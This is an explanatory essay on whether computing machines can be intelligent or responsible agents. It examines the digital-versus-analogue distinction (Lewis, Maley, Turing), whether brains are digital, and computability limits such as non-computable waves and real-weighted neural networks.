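# Can computing machines be intelligent or responsible agents? The digital-versus-analogue argument and the claim that machines lack planning and purpose

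## What is being claimed about computing machines?

Since the first electronic computers, philosophers and engineers have disagreed about whether a computing machine could be intelligent, act as people do, or be responsible for what it does. One old and still popular answer is no. On this view, a computer is a machine like any other. Its programs are strings of digits, its parts move as cogs do, and its apparent cleverness is an efficient algorithm, a finite procedure of definite steps that turns inputs into outputs. The plans and purposes belong to the people who build or use it. Ordinary speech gives this view some support. Preston points out in *What are Computers (if they're not Thinking Things)?* that people say mousetraps catch mice and dishwashers wash the crockery, usually without causing misunderstanding.

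No single author seems to defend the whole view. Its parts come from philosophy, theoretical biology and computer science, and a writer who supplies one part may well reject another, so any statement of it as one argument is a reconstruction. A fair one runs like this:

1. An agent originates its acts, and does so for ends of its own.
2. A program is digital and only carries out specified steps.
3. Whatever only carries out specified steps moves because something outside moves it, as a cog does.
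4. So the success of a program is efficiency and not intelligence.
5. So a program neither plans nor has purposes, and it cannot be responsible.

Jaeger (2023) gives the fullest defence of step 1 in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, arguing from biology. An organism continuously makes and repairs its own parts (autopoiesis), and therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, to stay alive. An algorithm's goals always come ultimately from a programmer, a designer or a data scientist. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) reaches much the same conclusion without the biology, arguing that agency requires an intention of one's own and that AI systems receive theirs from outside.

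Step 2 goes back at least to Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned and never finished. She wrote that the engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Preston adds that at the lowest level a computer's operations are purely mechanical (scan a square, erase a symbol, write another), and that a more complex computer only performs more of them. Wyard argues for step 3 in *Digital Computers will Always be Machines*, inferring from the determinism of digital systems that everything they do has an external source.

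The model case for step 4 is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to Wyard in *Robotic Agency*, it outperformed human judgement at chess without exercising anything like it. Preston makes the more general claim that computers deliver the product of a human activity without the activity taking place. According to *No Ghost in the Machine* in The American Scholar, crediting a computer with thought because its output resembles the output of thinking is like supposing that there must be an orchestra inside a CD player.

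### Which steps carry the weight

Step 1 is a conceptual claim about what counts as an agent, and no experiment on a machine could settle it. Step 2 is mostly a factual claim about machines, although much depends on what "specified" means. Step 3 is also conceptual, and the argument depends on it most, because it turns a fact about how a machine operates into a conclusion about where its acts originate. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, objects that humans also consist of mindless parts, so a mechanical make-up cannot by itself rule out agency. Step 4 combines an empirical question (how does the program get its results?) with a conceptual one (what would count as intelligence?). Step 5 contains three claims. Whether a system plans is largely an empirical question, if planning means choosing present steps by representing later ones. Whether it has purposes, and whether anyone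 could fairly blame it, depend much more on which theory of purpose or of blame is right.

The argument also needs some steps more than others. The word "digital" could be dropped with almost no effect, since a water wheel turns smoothly, without digits, and is still moved from outside by the stream. Step 4 could be dropped too, because someone might concede that a chess program is intelligent, in the sense that it solves hard problems, and still deny that it has any purposes. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, does the reverse, granting language systems agency but not intelligence. He holds that they do statistically, by working on the form of texts, what people do by working with meaning.

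Step 1 is harder to give up. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, count a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks it for dust as a low-grade agent, even though its makers chose the task. If they are right, a machine can be an agent even when people chose its goal, and the first half of step 5 needs a new defence. The denial of responsibility might well survive, because Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues for it on separate grounds. Keshet holds that moral responsibility requires an agent that can undertake commitments, which in turn requires states that mean something to the agent itself and a capacity to take its actions as its own, and that today's language models have neither. The argument does not depend on machines being digital, and it does not depend on their being deterministic either, because Keshet does not think freedom requires indeterminism.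 So a reader could reject steps 2, 3 and 4 and still accept the last clause of step 5.

### Programs, networks, language models and AI agents

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, compared the digital computer to a human clerk who calculates from a book of rules and may not depart from them. In the machine, a store replaces the clerk's paper and rule book, an executive unit performs the individual operations, and a control takes the instructions in the right order. A typical instruction is to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. A conditional instruction might be to go to the instruction in 6707 if position 4505 contains 0, and otherwise to continue with the next instruction. Conditional instructions let the machine repeat a series of operations until some condition holds. A program is a table of instructions.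 When a person has written it by hand, for example to work out a tax bill, each line corresponds to something the programmer had in mind, and someone who finds a wrong result can usually trace it to a wrong line. Most AI in the second half of the twentieth century was of this kind. List calls it symbolic AI, meaning the explicit processing of symbols with tools from logic.

A neural network is made differently. It consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers train a network by running examples through it, and when it makes mistakes, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. In a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, without anyone writing a rule for either.

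A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score z for every possible next token. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities, with the probability of token i equal to exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. The temperature T controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest-scoring tokens. A sampling procedure picks a token, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. According to Keshet, the usual procedures are to always take the most probable token, to draw from the k most probable, or to draw from the smallest group whose combined probability passes a threshold. Drawing tokens this way can produce different answers to the same question. Learning to predict text is only the first stage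 of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from further training after that stage and from extra computation at the time of use, which lets a model generate intermediate steps before its final answer.

An AI agent, in current usage, is a language model that developers have equipped with tools, such as a web browser or file editor, and that runs in a loop to carry out a task. The model's output triggers an action, and the result is fed back to the model as input for its next output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt as it carries out tasks with several steps, and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. Calling a system an agent does not by itself refute step 5. Facal (2026), in *Comparative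 Perspectives on Agency*, reports that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or any robust moral responsibility, and that their usage is in tension with philosophical meanings of the word. Jaeger would drop the term "AI agent" altogether and use "algorithm" instead.

This matters for step 2 because a tax program and a language model follow a program in different senses. The language model's network runs on an ordinary digital computer, under hand-written code that multiplies numbers, adds them and passes the results to the next layer. In that sense the machine only carries out specified steps, but those steps are arithmetic. Nobody specified how the model should answer a question about Portuguese verbs. Its answer depends on billions of weights that no person chose one by one, and researchers still poorly understand how those weights work together.

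Turing anticipated that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He also asked how a machine's rules can change if they already describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed and learning changes lesser rules that hold only for a time. He suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because statutes can change while it stays in place. Elsewhere in the paper he separated rules of conduct, precepts such as "stop at a red light" that a person can be conscious of and act on, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature applied to a body. The lines of a tax program resemble rules of conduct, at least for the programmer who reads them, while a network's arithmetic is closer to a law of behaviour.

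In defence of the view, Jaeger argues that the large datasets of modern machine learning only make the coding of the task indirect, since people have still programmed the model to do something specific, which is to find correlations in data in order to complete phrases. Rehak similarly attributes the variation that randomness produces to the developers' decisions, because they built the randomness in deliberately. These points are fair, but they change the claim. Step 2 was originally the claim that someone specified each step, and it is now the claim that someone specified the objective and the training method. Step 3 is plausible largely because of hand-written programs, where a person decided beforehand what the machine would do in each situation. Applying both steps to a trained network requires showing that a given objective and fixed arithmetic are enough to make something a cog.

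### No present machine, or no possible machine?

Turing asked whether any imaginable computer, rather than those then available, would do well in his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He suspected that people who make flat denials about all machines are generalizing, without noticing, from the thousands they have seen, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other. He compared this to the way most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark described the machines of her day and left open whether a later machine might "think for itself".

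Recent work contains the same ambiguity. Rehak explicitly denies agency only for as long as there is no artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities. Keshet's denial covers systems that learn by predicting the next token and produce output by sampling, so it would not necessarily apply to a machine built on other principles. Preston rules out agency in every future computer, arguing that greater complexity only adds more mechanical operations. Jaeger's claims are the most sweeping and not entirely consistent. He writes in one place that true general intelligence is "extremely unlikely" within the current algorithmic framework, and in another that a language model will never set its own goals and that no purely algorithmic system can be a true agent, even inside a robot. He does allow that general intelligence might one day come out of a biological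 laboratory.

A claim about present machines can become outdated as the machines change. Rehak in 2025 classed every existing system, including large language models, as a narrow tool for a specific task area. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes the leading systems as general-purpose and reports that they have passed professional licensing exams in law and medicine, though it also records failures at some basic tasks. A claim about all possible machines is unaffected by such evidence only to the extent that it rests on a conceptual argument, and the failures of current systems cannot support a conceptual argument either. Writers who cite today's errors as proof of what no machine could ever do are relying on the induction that Turing described.

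### Intelligence, agency and responsibility

Steps 4 and 5 deny that machines have intelligence, agency or moral responsibility, and arguments on both sides shift between these claims. Intelligence, in the plainest sense, is the ability to solve problems and to learn across some range of cases. Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely have things happen to one. In Keshet's example, a man who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has moved without acting. Moral responsibility belongs to agents who can answer for what they did and whom others can fairly praise or blame, so having caused something is not enough.

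AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has intelligence without agency, if solving a very hard scientific problem counts as intelligence. Chai and Railton note that people do not typically call such systems agents, because the systems only predict and categorise. Animals have agency without responsibility. They may be lively, cunning or independent, as a speaker remarks in a discussion preserved by the Gifford Archives, but we do not credit them with moral responsibility. Agency can also exist with very little intelligence. Chai and Railton give the example of a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A grain of sand carried along the same path by the current would not be acting.

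Some definitions close these gaps in advance. Jaeger includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals" among the marks of general intelligence, so nothing without its own goals could have it. Rehak holds that agency implies responsibility, among other things, which, taken strictly, would mean that a dog is not an agent. Both definitions are permissible, but a proof that machines lack agency in Rehak's sense would not settle whether they have as much agency as a dog or a sponge larva. Chai and Railton avoid the difficulty by treating agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy.

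Whether a machine could be conscious, in the sense of having experiences, is a further question. Turing thought there was some mystery about consciousness, but that his own question could be answered without solving it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, many traditions link moral agency to rationality, while sentience matters to whether a being can suffer certain harms. Consciousness matters to the present dispute only where an argument relies on it. Rehak's argument does, because he makes a moment of conscious decision part of agency. Jaeger counts a bacterium that swims up a nutrient gradient as an agent, though it has no cognition or intention at all, so his argument doesn't depend on consciousness. Keshet says that a thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who read it, since the device neither experiences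 nor understands temperature. He also counts the lack of evidence for a first-person perspective against language models. But he stays neutral on what ultimately makes a state meaningful to its owner, so it is unclear whether his argument would still hold for a machine that understood temperature but felt nothing.

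## What makes a machine digital or analogue?

Step 2 of the argument calls programs digital, which suggests a contrast with something analogue, perhaps a brain. But philosophers disagree about what "digital" and "analogue" mean, and whether some machines count as one or the other depends on the definition.

By the standard definition, digital means discrete and analogue means continuous. A discrete quantity changes in separate steps, like the number of coins in a purse, while a continuous one passes through every value in between, like the level of water in a bath. This definition fits the theory of computation well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains, a Turing machine (Turing's mathematical model of a computer) works on strings of elements from a finite alphabet. Unlike two triangles drawn with ruler and compass, two such strings cannot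 differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

Nelson Goodman gave a philosophical account of the received view in *Languages of Art* (1968). *Analog and Digital* (Lewis, 1971) summarises his account. A digital representation of numbers is "differentiated", meaning that one can in theory determine exactly which marks are copies of a given mark and exactly which number they all stand for. An analogue representation is "dense", meaning that between any two marks that stand for different numbers, however close, there could be another that stands for a number in between. John Haugeland (1981) looked instead at how devices read and write their marks. *Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley, 2020) reports his view that digital devices do this with perfect reliability and analogue devices only approximately. For example, a typist can copy a telephone number perfectly, but any copy of a pencil line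 will differ slightly from the original.

Lewis based the distinction on how a physical state represents a number, not on whether it varies continuously. In analogue representation, he proposed, the number is the value of a basic physical magnitude such as voltage, resistance or mass, possibly rounded off. In digital representation, the number depends on a combination of elements that each have only a few possible values. In his example, a row of 36 voltages represents a number, with each positive voltage counting as 1 and each negative one as 0. If U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on are the digits, starting from the right, and n is the base, the number is U₀ + nU₁ + n²U₂ + …, with n = 2 for the voltages and n = 10 for the wheels of a car's odometer. Lewis also used logarithms and square roots to construct a way of coding numbers in voltages that was neither analogue nor digital, though he admitted it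 was not useful. Proving that something is not analogue therefore does not prove that it is digital.

Maley made the analogue half of this account more precise. A representation of a quantity Q is analogue if it has some property P, such as height or voltage, whose amount specifies Q, and if P never falls as Q rises (or, on an inverted scale, never rises). The definition also includes a resolution, r. Values of P that differ by at least r represent different quantities, in the matching order. Smaller differences represent nothing, so the slight wobble of a clock's second hand after a tick does not change the time shown. Digital representation uses what Maley calls a number's name, meaning its numeral, rather than the amount of some property.

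### One temperature shown three ways

Maley illustrates the difference with thermometers. In one, a column of mercury rises one centimetre for each degree, so at 29.4 degrees it is 29.4 centimetres high. In another, a stack of discs, each a centimetre thick, replaces the mercury, and a mechanism adds a disc whenever the temperature reaches the next whole degree. At 29.4 degrees the stack is still 29 centimetres high. A binary display would show 29 as 11101, which means 16 + 8 + 4 + 0 + 1. In a typical circuit, five volts represents each 1 and zero volts each 0.

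| Display | At 29 degrees | At 30 degrees | Received definition | Lewis and Maley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury column | 29 cm | 30 cm, through every height between | Analogue | Analogue |
| Stack of discs | 29 cm | 30 cm, in one jump | Digital | Analogue |
| Binary digits | 11101 | 11110 | Digital | Digital |

The definitions disagree only about the stack of discs. Like the binary display, the stack has a limited number of clearly separate states, which someone could copy without error, but like the mercury, it gets taller as the temperature rises. Nothing in the binary display grows with the temperature like this. Between 29 and 30 degrees, one voltage rises, one falls and three stay the same. Between 31 and 32 degrees, a six-place display goes from 011111 to 100000, so five of the six voltages fall even though the temperature has risen.

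Maley admits that some representations count as both digital and analogue. Four strokes for the number four are digits in places, but the number of strokes also grows with the number represented. He calls this a degenerate kind of digital representation, partly because strokes cannot express fractions with a decimal point. Each element of the binary display is also analogue when taken alone, since the higher voltage stands for the higher digit, and only the whole row is digital.

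### Analogue computers that moved in steps

Some real computing machines have been like the stack of discs. Vannevar Bush's differential analyser, described in 1931, was continuous, as expected of an analogue machine. In a simplified version of one component, a small upright disc rests on a turntable that rotates at constant speed. The disc turns faster the farther it is from the turntable's centre, and at the exact centre it does not turn at all. If its distance from the centre follows the value of a function, its total number of turns gives the area under the function's curve. Later machines did the same kind of work with voltages.

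Engineers also built analogue computer parts whose output jumped from one value to another. Maley describes a step-function generator in which a rotating arm touches one wire after another, each joined to a resistor at a different point. As the arm moves, the output might jump from 9.6 volts to 7.5 and then to 2.1. Engineers used these jumps because a smooth approximation to a step leaves small errors, and a component that adds up its input over time turns them into a steadily growing drift. The output is discrete, but 7.5 volts still represents the number 7.5, as it would elsewhere in the machine.

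Lewis had imagined something similar without knowing whether real computers used it. His other example was a device that multiplies x by y with containers and valves. Someone puts x grams of a fluid in one container and y grams in another. The first drains at a constant rate, so the time it takes to empty is proportional to x. Meanwhile, a third container drains into a fourth at a rate proportional to y. When the first is empty, the fourth holds the product. The method is the same whether the fluid is water or one-gram metal pellets, and Lewis thought it would be odd if switching to pellets turned an analogue computer into a digital one.

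Haugeland was willing to accept that kind of result, and replied to Lewis that such a device is as digital as a stack of silver dollars, even when a croupier "counts" them by height. Katz, in *Analog representations and their users*, makes the answer depend on facts about the user. That would suit the croupier's stack, since one person might count the coins and another judge the height by eye. A defender of the received view could say that a machine with both smooth and stepped parts is a hybrid. Maley answers that actual hybrid computers needed a converter between their two halves, which would, for example, take in seven volts and put out the digits 0111. The step-function generator needed no converter, because its output could go straight into the next analogue component.

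In *Varieties of Analog and Digital Representation*, Schonbein (2014) defends the received view on different grounds. He argues that it emerges from the theory of computation and explains what engineers do when they design digital circuits. To the extent that the alternatives are justified, he argues, they show only that particular fields, most notably the psychology of mental imagery, use the words in their own senses. He distinguishes the medium from the format built out of it, since engineers can impose discrete symbols on a continuous medium. He also objects that Maley wants everyone to restrict "digital" to place-value numerals.

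Schonbein is probably right about how most people use the words, and examples of old machines cannot show that this usage is mistaken. But it helps to have separate names for two different properties. Maley (2009), in *Analog and Digital, Continuous and Discrete*, proposes keeping all four terms, using "discrete" and "continuous" for how a thing varies and "analogue" and "digital" for how it represents. This distinction is especially useful for an argument about cogs. If "digital" just means discrete, toothed wheels that move in steps are already digital, and comparing a digital program to a cog adds nothing. On Lewis and Maley's definitions, a cog in a mill is neither digital nor analogue, because it does not represent anything.

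### Everything really moves continuously

Turing classed digital computers among the "discrete-state machines", which jump or click from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel with three positions, q₁, q₂ and q₃. Once a second it turns through 120 degrees, from q₁ to q₂, q₂ to q₃ or q₃ back to q₁, unless a lever stops it. A lamp lights only when the wheel is in q₃. These rules describe the machine completely, and anyone who knows the wheel's present position and the lever's future settings can work out every later position. The computer then working at Manchester was a machine of the same type, but it had about 2 to the power of 165,000 possible states.

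Turing added that strictly speaking there are no such machines, because "everything really moves continuously." The wheel passes through every angle between one click and the next. A light switch has positions between on and off, which people can ignore for most purposes. In a computer chip, a voltage rising from zero to five volts passes through every value in between. Engineers treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, and they design the circuits so that the voltage is safely inside one of these ranges whenever another part of the circuit responds to it.

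So "digital" names a level of description, but the label is not arbitrary, because the description works only if somebody has built the device to fit it. Turing pointed out that the design of a discrete-state machine keeps small errors from growing as they can in the universe at large, where moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre could decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Even for the physical machine, reasonably accurate knowledge of its state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of its state many steps later.

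This makes it risky to move between the two levels in an argument. "The computer only manipulates digits" and "the computer is only matter in motion" can both be true of the same chip, but the motion is as continuous as in any analogue circuit.

### Which kind is the brain?

The idea that brains are digital is nearly as old as the electronic computer. A neuron sends a signal by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse, and typically either fires or does not. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts concluded in 1943 that neurons work like logic gates, the components that combine binary digits in a computer. The Brains Blog's *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* recounts how Turing's remarks changed. In 1947 he implied that brains were digital computing machines, in 1948 he called them probably continuous, and in 1950 he wrote that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine". When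 McCulloch, Pitts and others debated the question at a conference in 1950, they noticed they were using "digital" and "analogue" in at least three senses. Pitts said that the two were not logical opposites and that there was a third possibility.

The spikes are good evidence of discreteness, but much of the information they carry seems to lie in their rate. Wikipedia's *Neural coding* describes a 1926 experiment in which Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman hung different weights from a muscle and recorded from its sensory nerves. Heavier weights produced more spikes. Maley considers such firing rates a paradigm of analogue representation because the rate rises with the magnitude it represents. His definition allows this even though the spikes are separate events.

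Spikes also differ from binary digits in their timing. Binary digits reach a computer's circuits in a regular sequence, which the machine divides into blocks of, say, 16 or 32. Brette points out in *Rate vs. timing (XVII) Analog vs. digital* that spikes can arrive at any moment. Other signals in the brain are graded, meaning that they vary by degree. The voltage across a neuron's membrane rises and falls before any spike occurs, and if the exact voltage affects the next cell, and not just whether a spike occurred, the signal is continuous.

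Eliasmith (2000), in *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?*, nevertheless argues that the brain is digital. He defines discreteness relative to a scale. Allowing for brief transitions, a system is discrete in time at a scale Δt if its state stays constant throughout each interval of that length, and discrete in state at a scale Δx if its values are always whole multiples of Δx. He reasons that if the exact moment of a spike mattered, each spike would carry infinite information, because writing down an exact time takes infinitely many digits. Noise rules this out. Nerve fibres blur the timing by a few microseconds over ten centimetres, and the junctions between neurons are much less reliable. He cites experiments in which the neural code was most efficient at a resolution of 0.4 milliseconds and less efficient at finer ones, and concludes that the brain is discrete at a scale of about one millisecond.

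Eliasmith's evidence counts against the idea that neurons use infinitely precise quantities. However, he says he treats "digital" and "discrete" as synonyms, and a signal of limited precision need not contain any numerals. The mercury thermometer also has limited precision when read by eye. Eliasmith accepts that slide rule readings, too, carry only a finite number of bits. Since his argument applies equally to slide rules, it cannot show that brains work the way digital computers do.

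In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, Piccinini and Bahar (2013) accept that neural processes are computations in a general sense, but argue that neural computation is *sui generis* (of its own kind), neither digital nor analogue. Digital computation requires strings of digits and analogue computation requires continuous signals, and on the evidence typical neural signals are neither. Trains of spikes are graded, like continuous signals, but consist of separate all-or-none events. Piccinini restates the case in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (The Brains Blog, 2021), where he leaves open that some neural processes may be digital or nearly so.

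Maley thinks that neural computation is analogue, and Piccinini says he agrees with Maley's main conclusion, given the way Maley defines analogue computation. Their disagreement is mostly about the word "analogue", and both deny that the brain generally computes with digits. In *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation*, on The Brains Blog, Piccinini claims that informed writers more or less agree with that denial. He is a party to the dispute, so this is not a neutral survey, but the evidence from firing rates and irregular timing favours his side. That evidence does not settle whether a continuous brain could do anything that a digital machine cannot.

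### One network on two kinds of hardware

Artificial neural networks make the premise "programs are digital" harder to apply. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by weights w₁, w₂, … and adds the results to get w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. An ordinary chip represents a weight of 0.75 as a string of binary digits (in the simplest code 0.11, a half plus a quarter), and its circuits multiply and add these strings according to the place of each digit, so the process is digital on every definition.

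An engineer could build the same unit with voltages as inputs and electrical components whose conductance, the ease with which they let current through, is proportional to the weights. By Ohm's law, the current through each component equals its conductance times the voltage, and currents that flow into a shared wire add together. The current in the wire is therefore G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …, the same weighted sum, computed without numerals. On Lewis and Maley's definitions the unit is analogue, even if each component has only sixteen possible settings. On the received definition, the weights would be digital in that case.

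Analogue hardware of this general sort has existed for decades. Eliasmith reported in 2000 that engineers had used analogue chips to make artificial retinas and cochleas (the cochlea is the part of the ear that turns sound into nerve signals). These chips packed 10 to 100 times as much computing power into a given area as digital ones and used much less electricity, but they were less accurate and their accuracy varied more. Engineers have built "neuromorphic" chips, whose design imitates nervous tissue, with digital circuits as well as analogue ones, so the label does not show which kind a chip is.

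With the same weights, the digital and analogue networks would give nearly the same answers, with small differences from noise and rounding. A program that someone types is a string of symbols, so it is fair to call it digital. But a trained network is a set of numbers and a way of combining them, and numbers are neither digital nor analogue until someone chooses how to represent them. A language model is a slightly special case because its input and output are strings of tokens on any hardware, so an analogue version would need converters at both ends. However, a person typing a letter also produces a string of discrete symbols, and we don't infer from this that the typist's neurons are digital.

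Someone who holds that a network cannot act *because* it is digital would have to drop the objection if engineers replaced the binary circuits with adjustable conductances. An objection to how people designed and trained the network applies equally to the digital and analogue versions, so, as with the water wheel, it does not depend on the machine being digital.

The other half of step 2, that a program only carries out specified steps, is also less secure than it looked. The digital chip does perform a long series of small arithmetical operations. In the analogue network, however, all the currents into a wire combine at once, and the order of the layers may be the only sequence left. This is a problem even for Jaeger, who objects to algorithms rather than digits. If an algorithm is a procedure of definite steps, he would need to explain which steps the analogue network follows, or find a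 different reason for treating the two machines alike.

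## Can a digital machine do what a continuous brain does?

If nervous systems work with continuous quantities, a machine that moves in discrete steps might be unable to do what they do. Turing considered this argument in 1950 and acknowledged that a small error about the size of the impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the size of the impulse leaving it. A digital computer has to round quantities off, so its imitation of a particular brain would eventually diverge from the original.

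Turing replied by considering a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser. According to The Brains Blog, he was likening the nervous system to this machine without quite calling it an analogue computer. Suppose the interrogator in the imitation game asks for the value of π. A slightly inaccurate analyser might type 3.14 on one occasion and 3.15 on another. A digital computer cannot predict which of these a given analyser will type, but it can choose at random with suitable probabilities:

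| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

These answers average 3.1406, and Turing thought the interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. A long series of questions might reveal that the frequencies were slightly wrong, but a programmer could then correct them.

Predicting exactly what one analyser will do next is different from doing the sort of thing that analysers do. Rounding prevents a digital machine from making that prediction, but a second analyser could not make it either, and no person's brain can predict exactly what another's will do. So a digital machine's inability to reproduce the history of one particular brain does not show that it lacks any ability that brains have.

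However, Turing assumes that a program can compute suitable probabilities for a brain, as it can for a differential analyser. He also compares only outputs. A digital model of an adding machine really does add, but a digital model of a storm makes nothing wet. Comparing outputs cannot show which of these cases thinking and acting more closely resemble.

### Equations that no program can solve

People often argue that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is just another physical system. In *Computability in Quantum Mechanics*, Myrvold follows the logician Hao Wang in identifying two assumptions behind this argument. The first is that what happens in the brain, or in some other physical object, is enough to account for intelligent behaviour. The second, often unstated, is that algorithms can capture what physical objects do. The best-known reason to doubt the second assumption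 comes from Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who in 1981 described a wave in three-dimensional space whose starting shape a program can compute, although no program can compute its shape at a certain later time.

Here, a program computes a function F if, for any x and k, it gives a fraction within 2⁻ᵏ of F(x) after a finite time. The program can obtain x to whatever accuracy it needs, but it always works from an approximation. Its answer must therefore also be close enough for all numbers very near x, so a computable function cannot jump. For example, no program can compute the function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others. To compute it at 0, the program would have to distinguish 0 from numbers just below it, and no finite approximation is enough for that.

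The solutions of some equations behave similarly. Myrvold gives Jacques Hadamard's example, the two-dimensional Laplace equation. The solution is 0 along a line and starts to change at the rate sin(ny)/n as one moves away from the line. At a distance x, the solution is (exp(nx) − exp(−nx)) × sin(ny) / 2n². If n is 10, the starting rate is never more than 0.1, and the solution at distance 1 reaches about 110. If n is 20, the starting rate is never more than 0.05, but the solution at the same distance reaches about 606,000. Smaller and smaller disturbances at the start can produce larger and larger ones later, so approximate knowledge of the start does not determine the result even approximately. In 1983 Pour-El and Richards proved that, under mild conditions, a linear equation always turns computable data into computable solutions if and only if the solutions depend continuously on the data.

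Whether they do depends on what counts as a small change. For their non-computable wave, Pour-El and Richards measured the difference between two waves by the greatest difference in height at any point. On this measure a very low ripple is a very small change, however steep it is. But in three dimensions ripples can converge on a point, and the height of the peak they form there depends on how steep they were. Boche and Pohl (2022) note in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* that a Turing machine cannot in general compute the derivative, or slope, of a function, even one whose slope varies continuously. It therefore cannot in general compute the height of a wave that depends on slope in this way.

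The problem disappears if the measure is the wave's energy, which depends on slopes and speeds. Ketland (2000), in *Re: non-computable waves*, reports that Pour-El and Richards themselves showed that computable data always give computable waves on that measure. They also showed that the heat equation preserves computability. This is somewhat relevant to brains because, in the simplest model of a nerve fibre, voltage spreads along it much as heat spreads along a bar. Weihrauch and Zhong (1999), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, later proved that a Turing machine can compute how waves travel if it uses one of a related family of measures, or if it is given the starting wave's slopes as well as its heights.

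Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, asked whether someone could use Pour-El and Richards's wave to build a computer more powerful than a Turing machine. He allowed the experimenter highly idealised instruments. To start exactly the right wave, the experimenter would have to fix infinitely many of its properties, but measurement can guarantee only finitely many. Ever better approximations to the wave's height would not help, because the results need not converge. If the approximations also match the slopes, the results do converge, but the experimenter then needs a list of facts about the slopes that no algorithm can produce. The machine would therefore need a non-computable input to give a non-computable output. Weihrauch thought it very unlikely that anyone could build such a computer.

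None of this proves that nature is computable. Myrvold argues that nobody can test an exact prediction that changes abruptly with the slightest difference in the data, but he allows that nature itself may contain jumps. Ketland sees no reason in principle why non-computable processes could not exist, or why people could not use them in a machine. That may be so, but an argument against digital machines needs evidence that brains contain such a process, and the equations provide none.

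### Infinitely precise weights

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag reached a similar conclusion in the 1990s by studying neural networks in which units feed their outputs back to one another. These networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can if their weights are fractions, but they can also compute functions that no Turing machine can if the weights can be any real numbers, exact to infinitely many decimal places.

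The extra power comes from information stored in the weights. In a simplified version, all computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and one weight is the binary number between 0 and 1 whose nth digit is 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever. No program can work out all of these digits, but the network can read them from the weight. It doubles the number, which moves every digit one place to the left, and checks whether the result is at least 1. If so, the first digit was 1, and the network subtracts 1 before doubling again.

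This method soon fails because of noise, since every doubling also doubles the error. Suppose a neuron's voltage has a range of 100 millivolts and random noise shifts it by about 1 millivolt. Voltages closer together than that are hard to tell apart, so there are about 100 distinguishable levels, which is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The network could therefore read six digits, but the seventh would be doubtful. Cutting the noise to a thousandth of a millivolt would give 100,000 levels, which is still only 16.6 bits. Each halving of the noise adds one digit, so reading infinitely many digits would require no noise at all.

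These are round numbers for illustration, but real synapses, the junctions between neurons, may be even coarser. Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, cites a 2015 study by Bartol and colleagues that found about 26 distinguishable strengths per synapse, or 4.7 bits. A computer that uses 32 bits for each quantity can distinguish more than four billion levels. In 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that even arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce analogue networks to the power of finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. Any digital computer with limited memory is also a finite automaton.

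Noise removes the advantage that Siegelmann and Sontag's networks had, since a brain cannot use digits that it cannot preserve. The brain would still be hard to simulate, because it has tens of billions of neurons and somebody would have to discover which of its quantities matter and how they interact.

### Chaos and complexity

Tiny fluctuations could still matter if they grow, a point Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith emphasise in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Campero, Shiller and colleagues explain in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is that consciousness depends on chaotic interaction between brain, body and environment, while engineers design digital computers to suppress chaos, and such computers can at best approximate the equations of chaotic systems.

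Landgrebe and Smith also argue more broadly that nobody can engineer human intelligence, even approximately. They hold that engineers can build a machine to meet a given requirement only if they have a model that predicts its behaviour. Organisms are complex systems, whose possible states change over time and whose behaviour depends on context, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough for engineering.

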